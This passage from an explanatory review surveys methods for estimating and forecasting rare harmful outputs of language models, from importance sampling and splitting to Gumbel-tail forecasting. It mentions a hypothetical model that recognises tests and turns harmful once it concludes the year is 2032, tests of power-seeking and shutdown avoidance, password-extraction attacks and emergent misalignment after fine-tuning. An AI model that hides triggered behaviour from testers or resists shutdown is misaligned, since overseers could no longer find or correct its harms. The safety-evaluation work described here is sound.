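Counting harmful responses in a modest plain sample can expose some of these errors. If the rate were 0.01 percent, as estimated, 10,000 responses from the tested model would contain about one harmful response, but they would actually contain about 11. This check stops working once the true rate is too low for the plain sample to contain any harmful responses.

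Long responses make uneven weights more likely, because the weight of a response is the product of one probability ratio per token. If the tested model gives each of 200 tokens a probability 5 percent higher than the variant does, the weight is $1.05^{200}$, or about 17,000.

Importance sampling also does not correct the scorer's errors. With variant 1, a refusal has a weight of about 2, so one wrongly flagged refusal among 100 responses adds about two percentage points to the estimate, when the true rate is only 0.11 percent. Evaluators should read the flagged responses with the largest weights before reporting an estimate.

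### Tests against plain counts

Angell and colleagues checked importance sampling against plain counts from their 10,000 responses per prompt. For each of the five models, they chose one variant using a tenth of the 313 harmful requests, then used it to generate 1,000 responses to each request. Most of the estimates were close to the counts. Across their experiments, importance sampling matched the counts with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of about one in 10,000.

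They also measured sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and hallucination in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. They tested each behaviour with 20 harmless but leading questions, such as one about the mating habits of an octopus that doesn't exist. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as plain counting at every sample size, and its advantage was larger for sycophancy, the rarer behaviour.

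A more harmful variant is not always better. As the variants became more harmful, they also became less like the tested model, which made the weights more uneven. Angell and colleagues therefore chose the variant that seemed closest to the ideal one, and for every model it had the smallest error of the variants they tried.

The comparison leaves out every prompt with no harmful response in 10,000, including most of the prompts for Olmo-3-7B. Evaluators most need another method for these prompts. Leaving them out also distorts the reference near its lower limit. A prompt with a true probability of one in 100,000 is included only if it happens to produce a harmful response, and the plain count then puts its probability at one in 10,000 or more. The test therefore supports the method only down to about one in 10,000. Lower estimates, such as the one in eight million that Angell and colleagues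 report for one of the requests, are untested.

The evaluator needs a variant of the model to sample from and the exact probability of each response under both the variant and the original. Angell and colleagues' version therefore requires the model's weights, which outside evaluators don't have for most commercial systems.

### Events as rare as one in a billion

To check an estimate of one in a billion to within 10 percent by counting, Yang and colleagues would have needed about 100 billion ordinary responses. Instead, they chose events whose probabilities they could calculate without counting occurrences. In most cases, the event is that one particular token appears anywhere in a response of up to 50 tokens. Each ordinary response contributes to the reference probability even if the token never appears, because the model assigns that token a probability at every step. For their rarest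 events, the reference probability had a standard error of about 1 percent.

Their method, iterative unalignment, is importance sampling with a variant of the model that balances the two parts of the variance. They tested it on more than 300 events with GPT-2 Small and the 2.6-billion-parameter Gemma-2. In the single-token tests, for events with probabilities between one in ten million and one in a billion, it used on average over 800 times less computing than plain counting, including the computing needed to prepare the variant.

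The estimates are still rough. With GPT-2 Small and 128 samples per estimate, 95 percent of estimates for the rarest events were within a factor of about 16 (1.2 orders of magnitude) of the truth. Yang and colleagues report this figure because the usual measure, mean squared error, penalizes overestimates much more than underestimates. An estimate ten times too high adds 81 to the relative squared error, while an underestimate adds at most 1.

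An estimate that is off by a factor of 16 may still be good enough to distinguish one in a billion from one in a million. But a token's probability is easier to estimate than the probability of harm, because it is available at every step and no scorer is needed to recognise the token.

### Extrapolating from one sample

Another approach is to measure the failure rate where failures are common and extend the trend back to the tested model. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) does this for models that developers have fine-tuned to make a failure rarer. In one example, Qwen3-8B should write code that compares two secret values without revealing anything about them through its timing, and it fails if it writes an ordinary equality test. Two thousand responses usually contain no failures before or after the fine-tuning,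 so they cannot show whether it helped.

ALE uses a family of variants, numbered by a setting $\alpha$, in which the failure becomes more common as $\alpha$ rises. The logarithm of the failure rate $P(\alpha)$ often follows a nearly straight line until failures are very common. If $s$ is the slope at a measured point $\alpha^*$, the rate for the tested model at $\alpha_0$ is given by

$$\log P(\alpha_0)\approx\log P(\alpha^*)-(\alpha^*-\alpha_0)\,s.$$

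The evaluator gets $P(\alpha^*)$ by counting. The same sample also gives the slope, because

$$s=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{d\log p_\alpha(x)}{d\alpha}\;\middle|\;x\text{ is a failure}\right],$$

evaluated at $\alpha^*$. Each sampled failure has a probability that changes with $\alpha$ at its own rate, and the average of those rates is the slope of the line. The evaluator can calculate it from the token probabilities, so one labelled sample is enough. Unlabelled responses help to choose $\alpha^*$.

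For instance, if 12 percent of responses fail at $\alpha^*$, the slope is 1.8 and the tested model is five steps away, the estimate is $0.12\times e^{-9}$, or about 1.5 in 100,000. With a slope of 2.0, it would be about 0.5 in 100,000. A small error in the slope therefore changes the estimate greatly when the tested model is many steps away.

Reichherzer and colleagues compared ALE with direct counts for 41 targets, using 1,024 labelled responses for each measured point. Thirty-seven of the estimates were within a factor of three of the direct count, at rates down to about one in 100,000. Direct counting can take hundreds of thousands of responses at such rates.

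They also applied importance sampling to the same samples. Both methods worked for short expressions, where a failure has only one form. The results were very different when the model wrote whole functions, which can fail in several ways. The table shows five of the 12 function-writing targets. Coverage is the share of real failures whose exact program also appeared among the variant's failures. The last two columns divide each estimate by the direct count, so a value of 1 means they match.

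| Rate by direct count | Coverage | Extrapolation | Importance sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.012% | 0% | 1.31 | 0.013 |
| 0.010% | 0% | 0.86 | 11 |
| 0.008% | 12% | 0.12 | 0.041 |
| 0.39% | 90% | 5.03 | 1.32 |
| 0.019% | 97% | 1.88 | 1.08 |

In the top row, importance sampling gave a rate nearly 80 times too low. Its 95 percent interval ran from 0.8 to 2.0 percent of the direct count, so the confident underestimate in the invented example also occurred with a real model. When coverage was nearly complete, importance sampling worked better than extrapolation, which once gave a rate five times too high.

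Evaluators cannot calculate coverage without the direct count they are trying to avoid, but they can compare the two estimates without further sampling. In the top row, the estimates differ by a factor of 100, which is a clear warning. In the third row, they differ only by a factor of three, but both are far too low, so agreement between the estimates doesn't guarantee that either is accurate.

ALE reduces the number of labels needed more than the number of responses. A version of importance sampling that used labelled responses to choose its variant needed three to four times as many labels as ALE, but only about 10 percent more responses in total. That version chose from ALE's family of variants, and Angell and colleagues' variants might have covered more of the failures. All the evidence comes from short pieces of code written by fine-tuned versions of one model.

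### Splitting

Splitting reaches a rare event through a series of less rare ones. For rising thresholds $t_1<t_2<\dots<t_m$ on the harm score $s$,

$$P(s\ge t_m)=P(s\ge t_1)\prod_{j=2}^{m}P(s\ge t_j\mid s\ge t_{j-1}).$$

Suppose an event requires four steps, and each step has a 1 in 10 chance of happening given the steps before it. The event then has a probability of 1 in 10,000, but the evaluator only has to measure probabilities of 1 in 10.

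Eshra and colleagues estimated very long responses this way, using a method called RareTrap. It starts with 1,000 random prompts and sets the first threshold at the length of the 100th-longest response. It then makes small changes to the prompts that produced the 100 longest responses to obtain 900 new ones, rejecting any change whose response falls below the threshold. A standard acceptance rule keeps the remaining prompts in their original proportions. The 100 longest responses in the new set determine the next threshold, and the process repeats.

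For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort, three steps of 0.1 led to a threshold of 8,118 tokens, and 33.5 percent of the final set reached 20,000 tokens. The estimate is $0.1^3\times0.335$, or about one in 3,000, from 3,700 evaluations. The same number of random prompts would produce about one such response on average. If all the samples in each set were independent, the relative standard error would be 17 percent, and plain counting would need about 100,000 prompts, or 28 times as many evaluations, to match it. The real reduction is smaller because each changed prompt resembles the one it came from.

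RareTrap requires only prompts and responses, so it works through a commercial interface. The estimate then describes everything behind that interface, including any safety filter. Anthropic's filter blocked 73 percent of the initial prompts to Claude and about 30 percent of those in the final set.

The prompts are strings of tokens generated from random numbers, and Eshra and colleagues do not present the results as rates for real users. When they changed the model that defines the prompt distribution, some estimates changed by up to a factor of 100. In each of four comparisons with direct counts, RareTrap's average over five runs fell within the direct count's 95 percent interval. They make no claim about accuracy at rates lower than those compared. They also warn that tied scores can bias the estimate.

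Splitting needs a graded score that rises as responses get closer to the event, because a yes/no scorer provides no intermediate thresholds. If the worst responses come from prompts whose neighbours all look ordinary, the search can miss them and again underestimate the rate.

### Splitting partial responses

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) applies splitting to unfinished responses. Suppose 100 partial responses each have a weight of 0.01, and two of them look likely to become harmful. The evaluator copies those two until there are 50, each with a weight of 0.0004, and randomly reduces the other 98 to 50, each with a weight of 0.0196. The total weight is still 1. The model then continues all 100, and the evaluator regroups them in the same way at regular intervals. The estimated rate is the total weight of the finished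 responses that are harmful.

The estimate is unbiased no matter how the evaluator forms the groups, because all the text comes from the tested model and the weights account for every copy. The grouping does determine its precision. In the example, a harmful response from the promising group adds 0.0004 to the estimate, while one from the other group adds 0.0196. If the grouping is poor, most harmful responses come from the heavily weighted group, and the estimate is less precise than a plain count.

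Liu and colleagues tested this on toxic endings that a small model wrote for a children's story, using 14,336 responses per run. Their best version, which grouped partial responses by the model's internal activations at first and by toxicity score later, was as precise as a plain count of 2.2 times as many responses. Grouping by toxicity score alone was only as precise as a plain count of 0.38 times as many responses, and random grouping 0.18 times as many.

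They report that their best estimates were within 1 to 4 percent of the reference rate of 1.24 in 100,000, closer than Angell and colleagues' method came. That comparison is weak because the reference rate is itself uncertain. It comes from about a million responses, of which only 13 were toxic, so the true rate could be anywhere from 0.7 to 2.1 in 100,000. The spread between runs is better evidence, and by that measure their implementation of Angell and colleagues' method was less precise than plain counting.

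On three harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, the weighted ensemble's average over five runs differed from the reference by 14 to 26 percent, compared with 31 to 129 percent for Angell and colleagues' method. The harm rates were high enough to count, at 0.25 to 3.8 percent, and these results show no clear gain over counting. An average of five plain counts with the same sample size would have standard errors of about 7 to 28 percent.

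The weighted ensemble stands out more when the threshold changes. In another story test, Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity threshold from 5 to 3 after sampling and recalculated the rate from the same responses. The weighted ensemble's estimates stayed within 1 to 14 percent of the new reference, but the estimate from Angell and colleagues' method was 58 percent too low because a variant chosen for its extreme outputs had produced too few milder ones. Evaluators reporting rates at several thresholds should therefore choose a variant with the lowest threshold in mind, or use a method that samples from the tested model.

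### Tilted sampling

Splitting removes everything below a threshold. *Tilted sampling* makes outputs more likely in proportion to an exponential of their score:

$$p_\lambda(x)=\frac{e^{\lambda s(x)}\,p(x)}{Z(\lambda)},\qquad Z(\lambda)=\mathbb{E}_p\!\left[e^{\lambda s(x)}\right].$$

At $\lambda=0$ this is the ordinary model, and larger values of $\lambda$ favour outputs with higher scores. Outputs with the same score keep their original proportions. The importance weight is $Z(\lambda)\,e^{-\lambda s(x)}$, which depends on the output only through its score.

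If the scores follow a normal distribution with average 0 and standard deviation 1, a tilt of $\lambda$ only moves the average to $\lambda$. About one ordinary output in 32,000 scores 4 or more, but with a tilt of 4, half of the outputs do. A thousand independent tilted samples then estimate the original rate with a relative standard error of 7 percent. Plain counting needs about seven million outputs to reach the same precision.

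We cannot sample directly from a language model's tilted distribution, and $Z(\lambda)$ is unknown. Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, adapt techniques from statistical physics to both problems. They start with one response, cut it at a random point and have the model generate a new ending. They keep the new response if its score is higher, and otherwise keep it with a probability that falls exponentially with the drop in score, apart from a correction for length. Repeating this many times produces a chain of responses that follows the tilted distribution. To find $Z(\lambda)$, they run chains at several tilts and combine them. Scores that appear in more than one chain link the extreme outputs to the ordinary, untilted ones, for which $Z(0)=1$.

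Their demonstration used a model with eight million parameters that writes children's stories. They asked how often the model writes text that is very hard to read, and how often it writes text to which it assigns a very high or very low probability. These properties are not forms of harm, but they are easy to score without a judge.

Each response is an edited version of the previous one, so a chain can stay near one kind of extreme output for a long time and never reach another. Researchers can't tell from the chain alone whether it has missed a whole kind of failure. When Yang and colleagues tried the sampler on their single-token events, it found none of those with a probability below about one in 100,000.

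### Searching for inputs or examining internals

Rare harm can also come from rare inputs. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) define *low probability estimation* as the task of estimating the probability of a precisely defined event over a given distribution of inputs, when that probability is too small to find by random sampling. They studied three small models, with one, two and four layers, at temperature 0, so all the randomness came from the input. The event was that a particular token was the model's most likely next token. They ran each model on about 4.3 billion inputs from each distribution to establish the event's probability, which lay between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. The estimation methods could run the model only about 65,000 times.

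"Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models" compares two approaches to estimating how often a model produces a particular rare token. Importance sampling searches for inputs that produce the token and reweights them. The other approach fits a probability distribution to the model's internal activations and extrapolates to unseen cases. The paper's best extrapolation method, quadratic logit decomposition, splits the final activations for each input into two parts and treats the parts as independent. It can then pair the first part from any input with the second part from any other, so $n$ inputs provide $n^2$ combinations, or about 4.3 billion from about 65,000 inputs.

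Importance sampling was the most accurate on average, followed by quadratic logit decomposition. A simpler extrapolation, based on a normal distribution, was barely better than giving the same estimate for every token. Results varied widely across the eight types of input. Wu and Hilton also adjusted every method's raw estimates using the known probabilities of other tokens, which a real evaluator would not have.

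The Alignment Research Center (ARC), where both worked, nevertheless prefers the approach based on internals. ARC's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* argues that importance sampling fails whenever nobody can find an example of the event. It illustrates this with a model that computes SHA-256, a cryptographic function that turns any input into a scrambled string of 256 bits. Finding an input that produces a particular string is practically impossible, but estimating that string's probability is easy because the outputs behave like random strings, so each has a probability of about $2^{-256}$.

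*Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives an example more relevant to safety, in which a model behaves well until it concludes that the year is 2032. Testers could change the dates on the news articles it reads, but a capable model might notice other inconsistencies and recognise the test. The model might have three neurons that each detect one detail, and it might respond harmfully only when all three are active. If each is active for one input in 1,000 and they are independent, the estimated probability of a harmful response is one in a billion, even though no tested input has activated all three.

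That calculation assumes that the three neurons activate independently. If they were always active together, the probability would be one in 1,000, a million times higher. A method that examines a model's internals therefore needs a reliable way to decide which parts are independent, and nobody has one yet for large models.

ARC also prefers estimates based on a model's internals because they could be more useful in training. A developer could train a model to lower its estimated probability of harm. If the estimate comes from importance sampling, this amounts to finding harmful examples and training against them, which developers already do. Training against an estimate based on internals could help prevent failures that nobody has managed to trigger.

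In the same talk, Hilton acknowledged that methods that search for examples performed better. The team had moved on to theory and to simpler networks with random weights. It was working on a conjecture that an algorithm using a network's structure can estimate any quantity at least as well as random sampling.

### Comparing the methods

The figures below come from different models and events, so they can't be used to rank the methods. Wu and Hilton's methods and RareTrap estimate how often inputs from a chosen distribution cause the event. The others estimate how often the event happens for a fixed prompt, though ALE can also average over prompts.

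| Method | Access needed | Lowest rates tested | Saving over plain counting | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling (Angell and colleagues) | Model weights | About 1 in 10,000 | 10 to 20 times fewer samples | Misses failures that the variant rarely produces |
| Iterative unalignment (Yang and colleagues) | Model weights | 1 in a billion, for single tokens | Over 800 times less computing for the rarest events | Same, and estimates can be off by a factor of 10 or more |
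| ALE (Reichherzer and colleagues) | Token probabilities from both versions of the model | About 1 in 100,000 | About 1,000 labels instead of hundreds of thousands | The trend bends between the variant and the tested model |
| RareTrap (Eshra and colleagues) | Prompts and responses | About 1 in 4,000 | At most about 28 times fewer samples in the Claude example | Scores do not rise gradually towards the event |
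| Weighted ensemble (Liu and colleagues) | Ability to continue partial responses, and activations for the best results | About 1 in 100,000 | About 2 times fewer samples | Poor grouping makes it worse than counting |
| Tilted sampling (Dorman and colleagues) | Ability to rewrite the end of a response | About 1 in 100,000 in Yang and colleagues' test | Depends on how quickly the chain moves | The chain never reaches some kinds of failure |
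| Input search (Wu and Hilton) | Model weights | 1 in a billion, for single tokens | Useful estimates where counting finds almost nothing | Nobody can find an example |
| Extrapolation from internals (Wu and Hilton) | Activations | Same | Smaller than for input search | Parts treated as independent are not |

An outside evaluator with access only to prompts and responses can use RareTrap, provided the harm has a graded score. A developer with the weights can apply importance sampling and extrapolation to the same labelled sample, and also run a plain count. If the plain count is much higher than both estimates, the developer can read the harmful responses it counted to look for a kind of failure that the variant missed.

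## Forecasting harm at deployment from a small test

Users will send far more prompts than any test contains, and some of those will be more dangerous than every prompt in the test. Estimating the harm probability of single prompts, by importance sampling or otherwise, doesn't show how much more dangerous they will be. Jones and colleagues forecast this by looking at how the highest harm probabilities rise as prompts get rarer, then extending the trend.

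### Three quantities to forecast

Suppose users send $n$ prompts from the same distribution as the test prompts, with harm probabilities $p_1,\dots,p_n$. Jones and colleagues define three targets:

- The *worst-query risk* is the highest of the $n$ probabilities.
- The *behaviour frequency* is the share of prompts whose harm probability is above a chosen threshold $\tau$.
- The *aggregate risk* is the chance of at least one harmful output when each prompt gets one response, which is $1-\prod_i(1-p_i)$.

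All three quantities follow from one curve, $Q(n)$, the harm probability that one prompt in $n$ reaches. For example, $Q(100)$ is the 99th percentile. The forecast for the worst of $n$ prompts is $Q(n)$. The behaviour frequency is $1/n'$, where $Q(n')$ equals the threshold $\tau$. For the aggregate risk, Jones and colleagues draw $n$ random probabilities from the curve and put them into the formula.

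A test of 1,000 prompts measures this curve only up to about $n=1{,}000$. Everything beyond that is extrapolation.

### The Gumbel-tail method

The method starts by transforming each test prompt's harm probability $p$ into a score:

$$\psi=-\log(-\log p),$$

with natural logarithms. As $p$ rises from 0 to 1, $\psi$ rises from minus infinity to infinity. A straight line through the scores can therefore go on forever without predicting a probability above 1, and any score converts back through $p=e^{-e^{-\psi}}$.

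The next step is an assumption about the highest scores. Jones and colleagues assume that they behave like those of a Gumbel distribution, the case in extreme value theory where the tail index is 0. The share of a Gumbel distribution above $x$ is

$$S(x)=1-e^{-\epsilon},\qquad \epsilon=e^{-(x-\mu)/\beta},$$

where $\mu$ sets the location and $\beta$ the spread. For high $x$, $\epsilon$ is tiny and $1-e^{-\epsilon}\approx\epsilon$, so

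$$\log S(x)\approx-\frac{x-\mu}{\beta}.$$

The logarithm of the share is a straight line in the score, which we can write as $\log S(\psi)=a\psi+b$ with a negative slope $a$.

To find $a$ and $b$, the evaluator takes the ten test prompts with the highest scores. In a test of $m$ prompts, about $i/(m+1)$ of all prompts should score above the $i$-th highest, which gives ten points for an ordinary least-squares fit. For the prompt that is one in $n$, the share is $1/n$, so $-\log n=a\psi+b$ and

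$$\psi_n=-\frac{\log n+b}{a}.$$

Each tenfold increase in $n$ adds the same amount to $\psi$, which means that it divides $-\log p$ by the same factor.

In this invented example, the top 1-in-100 prompt has a harm probability of $10^{-6}$ and the top 1-in-1,000 prompt has $10^{-4}$. For simplicity, the line goes through these two points instead of ten.

| Prompt | $-\log p$ | $\psi$ | Harm probability |
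|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1 in 100 (measured) | 13.8 | −2.63 | 0.0001% |
| Top 1 in 1,000 (measured) | 9.21 | −2.22 | 0.01% |
| Top 1 in 10,000 (forecast) | 6.14 | −1.81 | 0.2% |
| Top 1 in 100,000 (forecast) | 4.09 | −1.41 | 1.7% |
| Top 1 in 1,000,000 (forecast) | 2.73 | −1.00 | 6.5% |

Each step divides $-\log p$ by 1.5. With a single logarithm, the harm probability would rise a hundredfold at each step, reaching 100 percent at one in 100,000 and an impossible 10,000 percent at one in a million.

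The same line gives the other two targets. About one prompt in 2.6 million has a harm probability above 10 percent. If 100,000 prompts get one response each, the chance of at least one harmful output is about 12 percent. This is much higher than the 1.7 percent for the worst prompt because the risks from many less dangerous prompts add up. For a million prompts, the chance is about 74 percent. Yet only about one in 750 tests of 1,000 prompts, with one response each, would contain a harmful output.

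Harm probabilities are not guaranteed to follow a Gumbel tail. Jones and colleagues argue for it partly by analogy with the scaling laws of model training, in which a model's average loss falls as a power of the amount of training. Training and trying more prompts are both kinds of search, so the harm probability of the worst prompt found might rise at a similar rate. The analogy is a reason to try the method, but the case for using it depends on how well it forecasts.

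### How accurate the forecasts were

For their main experiments, Jones and colleagues chose 19 questions about dangerous chemical and biological substances. A language model wrote 100,000 prompts for each question, designed to get the answer from the model under test. The researchers randomly divided these prompts into small test sets and much larger deployment sets, then compared each forecast with the true value in the deployment set. To forecast the worst prompt, they used test sets of 100 to 1,000 prompts and deployment sets of 10,000 to 90,000, and they tested two Claude models and their base versions.

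For each prompt, the researchers calculated the probability that the model gives one prepared harmful answer word for word. This takes a single pass through the model, whereas sampling thousands of responses to every prompt would have taken too much computation. A model can convey the same information in many other words, so the true probabilities of harm are higher than the calculated ones.

The log-normal method, used for comparison, fits a normal distribution to the scores of all the test prompts. It has this name because normally distributed scores make $-\log p$ log-normal. The table gives the mean log error, which is the average number of orders of magnitude between the forecast and the truth.

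| Target | Gumbel-tail | Log-normal |
|---|---|---|
| Worst prompt | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of prompts above a threshold | 0.76 to 0.84 | 3.3 to 4.0 |
| Chance of any harmful output | 1.3 | 2.5 |

An error of 1.7 corresponds to a factor of 50, but the errors were uneven. Most forecasts were close enough to be useful, though some were far off. The forecast for the worst prompt was within a factor of ten 72 percent of the time, and Jones and colleagues report 86 percent for forecasts from 900 prompts to 90,000. If the 1.7 and the 72 percent describe the same set of forecasts, the remaining 28 percent must have missed by more than three orders of magnitude on average.

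The Gumbel-tail method also errs in the safer direction more often, underestimating the worst prompt 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for the log-normal method. Going from 100 to 1,000 test prompts reduced its mean log error from about 2.0 to 1.3, while the log-normal method's error only fell from 2.4 to 2.3. The log-normal fit uses every prompt, so extra data mostly improve its description of ordinary prompts.

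The gap between the methods is widest when they forecast the share of prompts above a threshold. For this forecast, the researchers used the probability of a key word in the prepared answer, given the words before it, with thresholds from 10 to 90 percent. They made forecasts only where a test of that size would contain less than one such prompt on average. A curve that is slightly too low reaches the threshold only at a far larger $n$, so the log-normal method's moderate underestimates became errors of a thousandfold or more. Averaging the Gumbel-tail forecasts from many different test sets roughly halved their error, to about 0.4, so much of the error came from which prompts happened to be in the test. A developer with only one test can't reduce the error this way.

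In a smaller experiment that came closer to measuring real harm, Jones and colleagues sampled 100 to 500 responses per prompt from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those that contained a key word for the dangerous information. Their forecasts for the worst prompt had a mean log error of 0.17, compared with 0.47 for assuming that deployment would contain nothing worse than the test. When the worst prompt's harm probability was below 50 percent in the test but above 50 percent in deployment, the forecast was above 50 percent three quarters of the time. The task was easier in some ways, because the deployments had at most 10,000 prompts and the harm probabilities were high enough to measure with a few hundred responses.

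The researchers also forecast how system prompts, the standing instructions that a company gives a model, affect its choices in multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown. Their forecasts for the worst system prompt were off by an average of 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the log-normal method. Developers most need a forecast when no system prompt in the test has made the harmful choice more likely than not. In those cases, the errors were 14 points for the researchers' method and 18 for the log-normal method.

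### New wordings of the same request

In deployment, a model receives new wordings of the tested requests as well as new requests. Angell and colleagues collected 25 paraphrases of each of 309 harmful requests and found that paraphrasing often changed the estimated probability of harm by several orders of magnitude. They confirmed by ordinary sampling that the paraphrases with the highest estimates were more dangerous, drawing 100 responses to the original wording and 100 to the highest-estimate paraphrase for each of 100 requests. The share of requests with at least one harmful response rose from 11 to 61 percent for Llama-3.1-8B, from 17 to 64 percent for Qwen2.5-7B and from 5 to 31 percent for Phi-4. A test that uses only one wording of each request can therefore miss most of the risk, no matter how many responses it samples.

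They then tested whether some paraphrases could predict the risk of others. They put a random 30 percent of the 7,725 paraphrases in a test set and the rest in a deployment set. If $F(\tau)$ is the share of test prompts with a harm probability of at most $\tau$, the chance that the worst of $n$ new prompts is above $\tau$ is

$$1-F(\tau)^n.$$

If 1 percent of test prompts are above the threshold $\tau$, the forecast chance that at least one of 100 new prompts will be above it is 63 percent. The forecasts closely matched the results on the deployment set.

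This test was much easier than the one Jones and colleagues used. Each request had 25 paraphrases, split at random between the test and deployment sets, so nearly every request appeared in both, and the forecast was tested on new wordings but not new requests. The deployment set was also only a little over twice as large as the test set. Because $F$ comes directly from the test prompts, with no fitted tail, the formula gives a zero chance of exceeding the highest test value, however large $n$ is. Angell and colleagues suggest using their estimates in the Gumbel-tail method, in place of the probability of a prepared answer.

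### Ten points and a straight line

Why do some forecasts miss by so much? Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, trace the error to three causes.

One source of error is the noise in fitting a line to ten values. Even if the tail is perfectly straight, the best possible estimate of its steepness has a standard error of about a third of the true steepness. In the invented example, the forecast harm probability of the 1-in-100,000 prompt is 1.7 percent, but it would be 4.4 percent if $\psi$ rose a third faster beyond the 1-in-1,000 prompt and 0.5 percent if it rose a third slower. Schwarzer and Niekum show that the usual way of assigning a rarity to each of the ten values also makes the forecast too high on average, which may be why Jones and colleagues saw few underestimates.

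Another cause is curvature. A straight line predicts too little harm if $\psi$ rises increasingly fast as prompts get rarer, and too much if the rise slows. Fitting the line to more than ten points reduces the noise but can make the fit worse, as can lowering the threshold in the peaks-over-threshold method.

The third cause is the most serious. Suppose one prompt in 10,000 uses an unusual trick that works far better than anything else. A test of 1,000 prompts will miss the trick about 90 percent of the time, while a deployment of 100,000 prompts will include it about ten times. When the test misses it, the ten highest test scores come only from other prompts, and the forecast is too low. No choice of curve can fix this, because the test contains no information about the trick.

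Real prompts seem to cause such underestimates. Schwarzer and Niekum used toxic prompts from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT, and measured the probability that a model's response begins with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tried, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one of the larger misses, they extrapolated only eightfold, from 250 prompts to the worst of 2,050 prompts, and the forecast was 1.8 orders of magnitude too low.

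Jones and colleagues acknowledge that using only ten values makes the forecast sensitive to the particular test, and that a test may be too small to reach the true tail. They propose checking the distribution's fit each time and adding uncertainty estimates. These steps would help with noise and curvature but can't reveal a kind of prompt that the test doesn't contain.

### Training a model to fail predictably

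Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model instead of the forecasting method. During fine-tuning, they repeatedly split a large set of prompts into a small test set and a large deployment set. They apply the Gumbel-tail method to the test set to forecast the highest scores in the deployment set, then train the model to reduce the squared difference between the forecast and the actual highest scores.

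A model could satisfy this objective by becoming more dangerous, since raising the risk of ordinary prompts can bring the forecast line closer to the worst prompts. In a run without safeguards, the forecast improved but the highest harm probability rose from about 11 percent to over 50 percent. The main method therefore ignores any part of the training signal that would raise a prompt's risk. A further penalty discourages changes to the model's ordinary behaviour.

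They tested this with a password game, in which a model must keep a password from users who try to extract it. About one prompt in 300 was an especially strong attack. Each test set had 44 prompts and usually contained none of these attacks, while each deployment set had 891 prompts and usually contained at least one. On new passwords, the training reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60, so the error itself fell roughly eightfold. Training the model simply to leak less reduced the squared error by a factor of less than 6, as did correcting the original model's forecasts afterwards.

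That result has doubtful practical value because both kinds of training lowered the highest leak probability by about 40 orders of magnitude, and an accurate forecast is unnecessary at that level. A gentler version, which is meant to straighten the tail without lowering it much, is more relevant. It reduced the squared error by a factor of 4.4 in a harder password game and 3.2 on the toxic WildChat prompts, where the forecast improved for 33 of 40 new sets of prompts. It barely changed the model's ordinary behaviour, whereas the main method had ruined the model's replies in earlier runs on WildChat.

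Training against a risk score can also teach a model to fail in ways the score doesn't measure. The score in the password game covered only the first token of the reply, so a model could have learned to leak the password later. Schwarzer and Niekum checked 8,064 longer replies from a larger model. Before training, 388 contained the password, 170 of them only after the first token, and after training none contained it.

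To train the method, a developer first needs a deployment-sized set of scored prompts. Schwarzer and Niekum expect this to be worthwhile when the developer needs many later forecasts from small tests. Their models had at most 8 billion parameters, and the new test sets always contained the same kinds of prompts as the training sets.

### Traffic that differs from the test

Every forecast so far assumes that users send the same kinds of prompts as the test contains. Jones and colleagues did not test how accurate the forecasts are when users send different kinds. They argue that past prompts will represent future ones for many kinds of risk, so developers can build tests from earlier usage or from a small trial release.

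Evidence from OpenAI partly supports them. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took ChatGPT conversations with earlier models and had a new model write the next response. They used these responses to predict how often the new model would show each of 20 kinds of misbehavior after release. For GPT-5.4, the largest error was 21-fold, but most of the large errors came from differences between the test software and the live service. Without those differences, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. Predictions were also more accurate with recent conversations (mean error 1.75-fold) than with WildChat conversations from 2023 and 2024 (2.44-fold).

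These forecasts were of overall rates. The risk from the worst prompt is much more sensitive to a change in traffic. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two sets of prompts with almost identical distributions of risk scores can differ by any amount at the extreme if the deployment is large enough. In their password game, using only the mildest family of attacks in the test and the others in deployment raised the typical forecast error from about 1.8 to 3.7 orders of magnitude. Training the model with the same mismatch corrected most of this, but that requires examples of the deployment prompts in advance.

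The problem gets harder as deployments grow. The largest deployments that Jones and colleagues simulated were at most about a thousand times the size of the test, because checking a forecast for billions of prompts would be too expensive. They argue that forecasting at that scale requires only slightly more extrapolation on a logarithmic plot. That extrapolation is easy to calculate, but a billion prompts will include about 100 of any kind that occurs once in ten million, and a test of 1,000 has a 1 in 10,000 chance of including even one. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that their method has the same limit, since a failure that occurs once in ten million conversations will probably not appear in a simulation of one million.

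Attackers also don't choose prompts at random. The simulated attackers in Jones and colleagues' experiments wrote each prompt without seeing how the model had answered earlier ones. A real attacker can rephrase a request after a refusal, repeat whatever comes closest to working, and tell others about it. In the invented example, 100,000 random prompts with one response each have a 12 percent chance of producing any harmful output. Someone who found the worst of those prompts, which has a 1.7 percent chance of producing a harmful output each time, and sent it 100 times would have about an 81 percent chance of getting at least one.

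Jones and colleagues leave adaptive users to future work, but they suggest continuing to run the forecast after release. The developer would replace the test prompts with real traffic and could refit the line as users change their behaviour. This would give the developer early warning of an attack that improves gradually, but not of a new trick that works the first time someone tries it.

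## Counts and averages compared on fine-tuned models

Fine-tuned models are useful for comparing counts with averages because researchers choose the new training data and can test the model before and after training on it. The best-studied case is emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow kind of bad data leads it to give harmful answers to unrelated questions, often in only a small share of its responses.

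### The standard test

Betley and colleagues discovered the effect in 2025 by fine-tuning models on coding tasks in which the assistant wrote insecure code without warning the user. The models then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice. Their test has eight open questions that don't ask for anything harmful, such as "How do I make a quick buck?" *Conditional misalignment*, a follow-up by Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), samples 100 answers to each question at temperature 1.

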